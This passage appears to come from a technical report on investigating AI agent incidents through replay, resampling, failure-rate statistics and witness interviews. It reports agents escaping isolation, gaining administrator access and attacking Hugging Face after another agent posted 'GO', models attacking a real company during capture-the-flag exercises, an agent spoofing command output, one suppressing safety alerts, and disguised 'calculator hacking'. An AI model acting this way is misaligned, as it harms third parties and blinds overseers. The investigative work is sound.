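A serving program (the software that runs a model and answers requests) can in principle repeat any draw if it has the recorded seed. In practice, the program handles many requests together, and the standard function for making these draws in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, can treat a request differently depending on the other requests in the group. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a workaround in SGLang, an open-source serving program that lets the user attach a seed to each request.

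For each token *i* that could come next, SGLang computes a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 from the seed and converts it into noise $g_i$. It adds the noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad \text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

Noise with this distribution, called Gumbel noise, makes each token win with exactly its softmax probability. For example, the agent that wrote "Access denied, so I will" at temperature 1 might have a seed that produces the numbers in the third column.

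| Next token | Score | Number from the seed | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| report | 2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| retry | 1 | 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.52 |
| bypass | 0 | 0.95 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

The unlikely word "bypass" is chosen, and it will be chosen every time this seed is used with these scores. Its total is 1.16 higher than that of "report", so a tiny change in the scores would make no difference. In a long run, though, some totals will be almost equal, and a difference several decimal places in can then produce a different word, after which the model is continuing a different text.

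### Why the same request gets different scores

The same request can get different answers even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random draws and always takes the token with the highest score. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature 0 and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

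All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City". The answers kept diverging after that, so two picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time. If longer answers kept diverging at the same rate, the most common version of a 5,000-token answer would appear about three times in a million.

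The differences come from rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a computer kept only three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them up in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

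Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results were identical to the last digit. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers gave for why the order changes, which was that the chips do thousands of calculations in parallel and might finish them in an unpredictable sequence.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a serving program processes waiting requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the scores very slightly. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at that moment, even though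 their text isn't part of that user's input. An ordinary transcript doesn't record the size of the batch.

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) in which the order could change. The hardest to rewrite was the one for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Existing software would divide 1,000 earlier tokens into, say, four parts of 250, and into a different number of parts when the load changed. The new kernel always uses parts of 256 tokens and puts the remaining 232 in a last, smaller part. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

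The batch-invariant software was also slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 after that version got an improved attention kernel.

### Deterministic serving since 2025

SGLang adopted the new kernels within weeks. LMSYS tested them with prompts of different lengths in changing batches, 50 trials at a time. The ordinary software produced up to 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The average slowdown was about 34 percent with the two faster attention kernels, compared with 62 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It didn't yet work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or for models spread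 over more than two chips.

The same methods can make training repeatable. LMSYS and the developers of slime, a training program, ran reinforcement learning twice on a small model and got identical curves. Repeatability matters to an investigator who suspects that a failure began in training, though a small model is far easier to retrain than the ones in the 2026 cases.

vLLM, another open-source serving program, has a similar mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes. The developers call it a beta version and warn that it may reduce speed. However, they have verified it on a long list of models, including large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, and it runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. When several chips share the work on one model, vLLM also fixes the order in which it combines their results, except for some unusual model sizes. With the mode switched on, a fixed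 seed repeats the output even at a temperature of 0.7.

Investigators who use a model through a company's commercial interface need the operator's help to replay a run exactly, because they can't see the batch size or replace the kernels. Thinking Machines Lab wrote in 2025 that such interfaces gave varying answers even at temperature 0.

The operator also has to switch on a deterministic mode before the failure happens. If it is switched on afterwards, the replays will agree with one another, but they may all differ from the original, whose scores came from batches of unknown size. Slowing every customer's requests by a third would be expensive. The slowdown seems acceptable for tests of dangerous abilities, such as the ones that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic, because an operator runs far fewer of them and has more reason to expect a failure worth replaying.

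### What else an agent's run depends on

An agent's text also depends on what its tools return, and much of that will have changed by the time anyone investigates. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories its agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, wiped compromised machines and rebuilt a cluster. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials. A replayed agent that sent its old commands to these systems would get error messages where the original got files or, if the systems were still vulnerable, would attack them again.

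Timing can change a run too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. The run might have ended differently if the message had arrived after the first agent moved on to something else, so a replay has to deliver it at the same step, between the same two tokens.

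Replaying all of the roughly 1,200 agents on that board together would be a huge undertaking, but an investigator can replay one agent without the others. Their messages reached it as the results of its own commands, so the replay can use the recorded results instead of running the agents that wrote them. The replay should also use the original context summaries. A model usually writes its own summary when a run gets too long, and that involves random draws like any other text, so a new summary might leave out a warning that the original kept.

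A replay has to return the results the model originally saw, even if they were false. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL". The transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had set up a hidden process that ran a different command in its place. The replay has to return "SPOOFTEST" too, because running the visible command again would print "REAL" and make the replay diverge from the recorded run. The investigator needs other records to find out what actually ran on the machine.

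### The procedure

1. Restore the model. Load the weights that ran at the time and compare their fingerprint with the recorded one. A model in training changes with every update, so a developer may have dozens of saved versions, known as checkpoints, and a neighbouring one won't do.
2. Restore the serving software, with the same settings and the same type and number of chips. Batch-invariant kernels give the same result in any batch, but a different chip or software version may still round differently.
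3. Disconnect the machine from every network. Replace the agent's tools with a small program that holds the recorded results.
4. Load the first input as the recorded tokens, including the hidden instructions.
5. Set the seed of the original request. If the operator stored the random numbers themselves, feed those in instead.
6. Start the model. Whenever it issues a command, check that the command matches the record, then return the text that the model originally received, even if that text was wrong or incomplete. Insert context summaries at the points where the original run received them.
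7. Compare each new token with the record and stop at the first difference.

The first difference between the replay and the record is usually a good clue to what is wrong with the reconstruction, especially if the operator stored each token's probability.

| What the comparison shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The probabilities differ clearly from the first token on | Wrong weights, a missing instruction, or text split into tokens differently |
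| The probabilities match, but the model picks other tokens almost at once | Wrong seed or temperature |
| Everything matches until a tool result or a summary, then the probabilities change clearly | That result or summary is missing or altered |
| Everything nearly matches until two tokens were almost tied | Rounding, from a different batch size, chip or software version |

An investigator who finds a wrong input can correct it and restart the replay. Rounding differences are harder to remove, but the investigator can insert the recorded token where the replay diverges and let the model continue. The final report should state how many insertions were needed. Four in two million tokens, all at near-ties between candidate tokens, would be strong evidence that the reconstruction is right, while thousands would suggest that something else is wrong.

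If the replay differs from the recorded run, the difference should be corrected before the replay continues. The record contains only the results of the original agent's commands. If the replayed agent opens a different file, there is no record of what it would have found, so the investigator would have to build a simulation or make up a result.

Some gaps in a transcript don't prevent replay. The container resets that erased parts of the OpenAI transcripts also erased those parts from the agents' memory, so an investigator who knows which state the agent returned to can replay the run from there. Replay is harder when a transcript breaks off early or lacks a web page the agent read.

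### What a replay adds to the transcript

A transcript contains only the words the model wrote and the results it received. An investigator needs to run the model again to recover the words it nearly wrote and the internal activity behind both sets of words.

Instead of replaying the run exactly, the investigator can feed the recorded tokens through the model without generating new ones, and read off the probability it assigned to each. This forced pass is much faster than generating the tokens one by one, because they are all known in advance and the computer can process long stretches at once. It needs no seed, and it also yields the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that interpretability methods work from.

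A forced pass isn't quite exact, because software that processes text in bulk often uses different kernels from software that generates it. Thinking Machines Lab measured the difference in a training run where one program generated the text and another recomputed its probabilities. It used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence mostly stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, and fell to zero once the company made the two programs' arithmetic identical. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports a divergence of zero between vLLM and a separate training program, after engineers checked every kernel call. For most questions about an incident, a divergence of 0.001 is too small to matter.

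The more serious weakness of a forced pass is that it runs to the end with any text and any model, even if someone has altered the transcript or the investigator has loaded the wrong checkpoint. Improbable tokens may not always reveal the mistake. In an exact replay the model has to produce the text itself, and if it reproduces thousands of tokens, wrong weights or a missing instruction are unlikely. The engineers who simulated the USAir 427 crash could not check their work this way, because other assumptions could have fitted the recorder data too.

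Both methods provide the probabilities, which help an investigator decide where to look. Suppose the agent wrote "bypass" when that word had a probability of 9 percent and "report" had 66.5 percent. The failure then depended on an unlikely sample at that word, and the investigator can start experiments just before it. If "bypass" had a probability of 99.9 percent, the model was almost certain to write it, and the cause must be earlier in the text or in the weights. A single token's probability is not the failure rate, because an agent that writes "report" may still break in ten steps later.

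An exact replay also gives the investigator a baseline for experiments. If the agent behaves differently after the investigator removes a sentence from its instructions, the cause could be the missing sentence or an error in rebuilding the run. Reproducing the original token by token with the unedited instructions rules out such an error. The investigator still has to run the edited version many times, because changing one sentence changes the model's scores for every later token, and even a harmless edit could alter the outcome of a single run.

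### When nobody can run the model

None of this was possible for most of the OpenAI incident, because about 95 percent of the agents ran on the internal research model, which Wijk and colleagues could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had shut down the known workloads of that model family and locked the weights by July 23. On July 25, four days before the outside investigators first arrived, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys. In a July 28 statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model.

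The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident. Sol is similar in size to the research model, but OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, the traits under investigation. Sol could not replay the research model's runs because different weights give different scores from the first token.

The July 28 statement gives no reason for the lockdown. OpenAI's August account lists the quarantine of the weights as part of its security response, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. The lockdown is easy to justify on security grounds. Agents running on this model had escaped from their isolated environment, obtained administrator rights and left tools behind. On July 19, agents running on a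 different internal model found signing keys and code from the earlier attack in a shared cache and used them to regain administrator access. A new run of the research model on the same network might have done the same. Encryption also makes the weights harder to steal, and anyone who stole them would have had a model that was very capable at hacking.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's own standard is that investigators should be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. The terms METR accepted at OpenAI also fell short of this standard by excluding the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other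 circumstances, which is hard to answer without a working model.

OpenAI had good reason to keep the model off any machine connected to its network, but much less reason to keep it from investigators altogether. A replay needs no internet access or live tools. Recorded results replace even the package server through which the agents escaped. Replaying recorded runs on a separate computer with no network connection is one of the safest ways to use a dangerous model.

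Setting up such a computer takes care, because one of the agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around its container, so software isolation alone would not be enough. OpenAI could hardly have set one up before the investigators' first visit, which began on July 29, the day the two sides agreed on the investigation. But a month passed between the shutdown and the publication of the investigators' report on August 26, which was probably long enough to prepare an isolated machine for at least a few of the most important runs.

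OpenAI did keep the weights, which matters more in the long run than the delay. A deleted checkpoint cannot be recovered, and retraining with the same recipe would not normally produce the same model. Encrypted storage protects the weights as evidence, but investigators do not have the key, whereas crash investigators can enter the hangar where wreckage is kept. OpenAI has said that it will decide case by case whether models can run again, under restrictions on their environment and network. An isolated replay could meet those conditions. How exact it would be depends on whether the company stored the seeds and how its servers handled batches at the time.

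Even a perfect replay would not have answered the main question, which is why the agent carried on after it paused and read "GO". It would show exactly the same words each time, but not whether the message, the deadline or the agent's training made it continue. Replaying the run also wouldn't show how likely this behavior was, because a replay reproduces a one-in-a-thousand event as reliably as a common one. When Anthropic resampled a run in which its research model had called off an attack, the model usually kept attacking, whereas in an exact replay it would stop every time.

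## Re-running the model to measure how often it fails

To find out whether a failure was typical, an investigator has to run the model many times under the same conditions, letting the random draws vary, and measure how often the failure happens. One new run isn't enough, because the failure could appear or not by chance. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about written reasoning in *Thought Branches*. A chain of thought is one of many that the model could have written, and they consider it inadequate on its own for working out what influenced a decision.

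The *failure rate* is the share of runs, under stated conditions, in which the failure occurs. The conditions include the model version, the temperature, the instructions, the tools, the starting point and the length of the runs. Small differences in these conditions can change the rate greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent with the most effective rewording.

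The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. When Anthropic restarted Claude Opus 4.7 from its transcript without changing anything, the model acted against the real company's website in about 69 percent of the continuations. In 48 percent it only read pages or user data, and in 21 percent it went further, for instance by scanning the site or trying to get past a login. Either 69 or 21 percent could be called the failure rate, so readers can't interpret the number without knowing the definition.

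### Restarts and fresh runs

An investigator can resample from a chosen step of the transcript, which puts the model in the exact situation of the incident and skips the hours of work that led up to it. Alternatively, the investigator can give the model the original instructions and run the whole task again.

The two designs measure different but related things. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on training agents to use tools, states that the chance of a fresh run succeeding by a certain route is the chance of reaching a point on that route times the chance of success from there. The same holds for failures. If 2 percent of fresh runs reach the internet and 80 percent of those go on to break into something, the failure rate for the whole task is 1.6 percent. Reporting only the 80 percent would make the failure look fifty times as common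 as it is.

Resampling also doesn't show that the earlier part of the transcript caused the failure. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that restarts estimate what the earlier text leads to, not what would have happened without it. If 80 percent of restarted runs fail and 80 percent of fresh runs do too, the earlier text didn't make the failure more likely.

Another problem is that the restarted model reads its own earlier misbehaviour. Models tend to continue in the manner of the text they are given, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misconduct in its resamples may simply continue harmful behaviour already in the transcript. An investigator can check for this by restarting from several points, including one before the first harmful act. If the failure rate rises steadily at later restart points, the accumulated text may be part of the cause.

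In both designs the model soon departs from the record, and someone has to supply results for its new commands. Anthropic had a Claude model make them up. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how convincing made-up results can be, using about 120,000 coding sessions by agents inside OpenAI. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

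Fresh runs avoid the inherited misbehaviour, but someone has to rebuild the entire setting. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Claude Mythos 5 exercise, the model took severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 75 to 87 percent. That interval covers only chance, and the setting adds more uncertainty than chance does. Anthropic warns that the rate is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the program that ran the exercise actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated at least part of its surroundings as fake, correctly this time because the exercise was simulated.

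### How many runs are enough

Suppose that each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all avoid the failure is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for *n* gives roughly 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in 20 runs | Chance of appearing in 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
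|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 29,956 |

If none of *n* runs fails, the same calculation gives an upper 95 percent limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Three hundred runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent, which would be alarming in an agent that thousands of people use.

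Long tasks are hard to re-run this many times. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 20 hours each, 30,000 fresh runs would take 600,000 hours, or 68 years if the operator ran them one after another.

Seeing a failure once also takes far fewer runs than measuring its rate. An investigator who sees three failures in 30,000 runs can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 3,400. The relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so estimating the rate to within about 20 percent takes around 100 failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 runs, that requires about a million runs.

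### Correlated runs and unreliable graders

Runs that share a starting point are not independent evidence about the model in general. A thousand continuations from one step of one transcript measure the failure rate at that step very precisely, but provide little evidence about the rate in similar situations. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at many points in its transcript, it noted that sampling more answers at the same points would hardly have improved the precision.

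*Divergent Paths* (2026) measured how much an agent's earlier steps determine the outcome, using agents that gather evidence and then make a medical diagnosis. For each model, the experiment took 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, ran each case ten times, and resampled the final diagnosis ten times per run. The evidence the agent had gathered mostly determined the outcome. But in a substantial minority of weaker models' runs, the same evidence could lead to either a right or a wrong diagnosis.

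Statisticians correct for this by converting the number of runs into an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of continuations from each starting point, and ρ is the correlation between two continuations that share one. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand runs are equivalent to only 39 independent runs when spread over 20 starting points, and to 333 when spread over 200. An investigator with a fixed number of runs should therefore use many starting points and few continuations from each, unless the question concerns one particular moment.

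With so many runs, researchers usually need another model to classify which ones are failures. Suppose this grader catches 95 percent of real failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs. If half of all runs fail, the measured rate will be 48 percent, which is close to the true rate. But if only 1 in 10,000 runs fails, a million runs contain 100 failures. The grader flags 95 of them along with 9,999 harmless runs, so the measured rate is about 1 percent, a hundred times too high.

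If the investigator has measured the grader's sensitivity *s* and its false-alarm rate *f* on runs that people have checked, the reported rate *r* can be corrected:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

This doesn't help much for rare failures, because *r* and *f* are nearly equal and a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them. A person then has to read the flagged runs, along with a random sample of the others to find failures the grader missed. Anthropic relied heavily on model graders and could not check all their verdicts by hand. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, where the same grader's errors partly cancel out, and advises more caution about absolute rates from a single grader.

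### An ending that was mostly luck

The internal research model stopped its attack at action 1,238, when it recognised a real company. Anthropic restarted the model from this point repeatedly and let each continuation run for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 percent of these continuations.

At a stop rate of 5.5 percent, an investigator who re-ran the ending 20 times would have a 32 percent chance of never seeing the model stop ($0.945^{20} \approx 0.32$). The investigator might then suspect an error in the transcript, but seeing no stops in 20 runs only shows that the stop rate is probably below about 14 percent. The investigator would need 53 re-runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the recorded ending at least once.

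The figure covers only ten actions, and Anthropic notes that the model might well have stopped later. If each decision to continue is fairly independent of the earlier ones, even a model with a low chance of stopping will probably stop eventually, but if the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that continues now may continue indefinitely. The table shows both extremes, with the independent case assuming a constant 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions.

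| Actions after the restart | Share stopped if decisions are independent | Share stopped if decisions are fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 43% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 94% | 5.5% |

Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth. Continuations of 100 actions would help settle this, although the simulated tools would have more opportunities to go wrong. The recorded run already gives some reason to doubt the independent column. The model began breaking into neighbouring systems at about action 772, more than 460 actions before it stopped. With a constant 5.5 percent chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have lasted that long only about 7 percent of the time. Its chance of stopping was probably lower for most of the attack and rose when it noticed the company's name. Anthropic also chose the restart point because the model had stopped there, so 5.5 percent may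 be close to the highest stopping rate at any point in the attack.

### Mistakes that came back

When Anthropic replayed the research model's earlier deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model again took it for a replica in 75 percent of the replays. The original transcript also shows the model recovering from this mistake, but readers can't tell from the text that the mistake is common and the recovery rare. The mistake is therefore the better place to look for a cause.

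Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company four times without anyone restarting it, each time after failing to find its answer on the intended target. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs in which Opus 4.7 left the company alone. But four attacks make a fluke very unlikely. If the chance of an attack had been 1 in 1,000 per run and Anthropic had run the exercise 100 times, the probability of four or more attacks would have been about four in a million.

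However, the runs may not have been fully independent. During the attack, the model found accounts on the company's site with names such as "ctf@example.com". CTF stands for "capture the flag", the type of security exercise the model was doing, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left the accounts there. Such traces could have made the model more likely to treat the site as part of the exercise in a later run, so an investigator should put the runs in chronological order and check which could have been affected by others. Resampling supports the view that the error was habitual, since questions about who owned the site or whether the model had permission came up in only 1.5 percent of re-runs.

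### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Some failures are too rare to measure by running the model over and over. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, proposed forecasting them from a small set of test requests. For each request they work out its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A request with a probability of 1 in 10,000 looks harmless to anyone who tries it once. If users send *n* requests with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

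$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Much of the risk comes from the few worst requests, and a small test set probably doesn't contain them. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces $-\ln p$ by about the same proportion, where $p$ is the worst request's probability. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives 6.1, or 0.2 percent, for the worst of 10,000 requests, and one more gives 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it.

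Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst request were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the test set.

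Several groups have since worked on the probability of a rare output to a single fixed request, which is closer to an investigator's problem. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample *k* answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

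Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and the altered model assign to answer $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, make the same kind of correction but create the altered model by retraining its weights, so they don't need examples of the failure to start. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They pause a large group of half-written answers at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading for the failure, and drop some of the others. They then adjust how much each answer counts so that the total stays the same.

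| Method | Failure estimated | Samples per estimate | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers, about 1 in 10,000 | 500 | Similar to direct sampling with 10 to 20 times as many |
| Yang and colleagues | Specified outputs, rarer than 1 in 10 million | 128, after retraining | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16, on average |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories, about 1 in 80,000 | 14,336 | Average of 40 estimates within 1 to 4% of the reference for the best versions |

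The method in the last row is less accurate than it looks, because its individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself. An investigator who ran it only once could be far off. It was also only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Yang and colleagues' method was more than 800 times as efficient for one set of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, even counting the retraining, but they tested it only on models with up to about 2.6 billion weights. All three methods need access to the model's internals, and none of these tests involved an agent working through hundreds of actions.

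OpenAI's method uses realistic situations but can't measure such rare events. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer, had a new model write a replacement, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these predicted rates with the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, and that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

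The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, they restarted GPT-5.4 from its own post-release conversations, which should have reproduced the real rate. The rates still differed, so they attributed most of the error to differences between the test software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Investigators of an incident can run the same check by restarting the model from ordinary runs whose failure rate they already know.

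For a long agent run, an investigator can also estimate the rate of a rare failure by dividing it into stages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fresh runs reach the internet. Restarting each of those 100 ten times from that point gives 1,000 continuations, of which 50 find a real company's system. Restarting each of those 50 twenty times from there gives another 1,000, of which 20 attack the system. The estimated rate is 10 percent times 5 percent times 2 percent, or 1 in 10,000, from 3,000 partial runs instead of 30,000 complete ones. The estimate is less precise than one based on 20 independent attacks, because many of the later runs share the same beginnings. The method also requires fresh runs at the first stage, because the incident's transcript records only one path to the failure.

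## Interviewing the reporter and questioning the model

An investigator can ask people for information that a failure rate doesn't include, such as what the user wanted from the agent, whether an engineer had just changed a setting, and how much damage the failure did. The investigator can also question the model, which will answer fluently, but unlike a person, it doesn't remember the event and can only read the record of it.

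### How NASA calls reporters back

In a *callback interview*, an analyst asks the person who filed an incident report for missing details. The practice is well established at the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use the system to report unsafe events voluntarily and in confidence. Its newsletter, *Callback*, is named after these phone calls, according to Flying magazine.

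NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data up to December 2023, describes how a report is handled.

1. The reporter fills in a form, online or on paper. A strip at the top identifies the reporter.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. If it describes a current hazard, they can warn whoever is able to fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and select some for detailed study.
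4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something, and adds the answers to the record.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and removes the name, address, and date and time stamp from its own files.
6. After quality checks, the anonymous record goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

The analysts who call reporters know the work they are asking about. A presentation by the Aviation Safety Reporting System (2008) describes them as mostly retired airline pilots, controllers and mechanics, with at least ten years in aviation and an average of 35.5. Someone with that background will notice if a pilot who missed an assigned altitude hasn't mentioned whether the autopilot was on. For special studies, the analysts conduct structured interviews, in which they ask every reporter the same questions.

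Calling a reporter is optional, and analysts have to choose whom to phone because NASA receives so many reports. It received 106,087 in 2023, about 408 per working day, and now says it receives more than 10,000 a month.

A call is useful because the reporter was there and may remember things that no instrument measured. After the Eastwind incident, the captain could tell investigators that the rudder pedal had felt stiffer than normal. A reporter can also explain why the crew did something, such as turning early because they misheard a clearance. Reporters have an incentive to be candid, too. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, waives fines and licence suspensions for people who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone with a violation in the previous five years.

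Human witnesses still make mistakes. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, compared with 34.0 for those asked about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students in a "smashed" group and 7 of the 50 in a "hit" group remembered broken glass, though the film had shown none.

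People can be wrong about their own reasons too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they said they chose for quality, and none of them mentioned position.

### What people can say about an AI failure

The user can explain what they wanted the agent to do, which accounts and files they gave it, what they noticed at the time, and what they lost because of the failure. An engineer can explain what a test was for, which safeguards were off, and what had changed since the last successful run.

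In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a researcher had told an agent not to post anything in Slack, a workplace chat service, while the agent searched it for employee feedback. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agent later treated this instruction as a reason to suppress automatic safety alerts. The transcript contains the instruction, but the researcher is the best source on what it was meant to cover.

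People can also explain how the records were collected. During the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers "in some depth" about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had compiled the datasets. OpenAI told them it had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. That probably explains why the set missed so much of what the agents had said and done on their message board.

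Several of the researchers said the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the attack. This made the July board look like part of a pattern, and investigators with access to the earlier transcripts could check the researchers' claim.

Nobody at OpenAI could say from memory why the agents attacked, because the engineers had trained the model but hadn't made its decisions. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had sometimes included working with other agents, which might explain why they followed requests from the board. This is an informed guess, and Wijk and colleagues could not pursue it under the terms of the investigation. They also could not question the main model, which had been deactivated.

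The nine researchers also worked for the company whose model had failed. Employees may worry about their jobs or about breaking confidentiality. METR's later agreement with Anthropic permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators. Developers could also copy the FAA's waiver by promising not to discipline an engineer who promptly reports an honest mistake, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet.

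### Removing names without losing the logs

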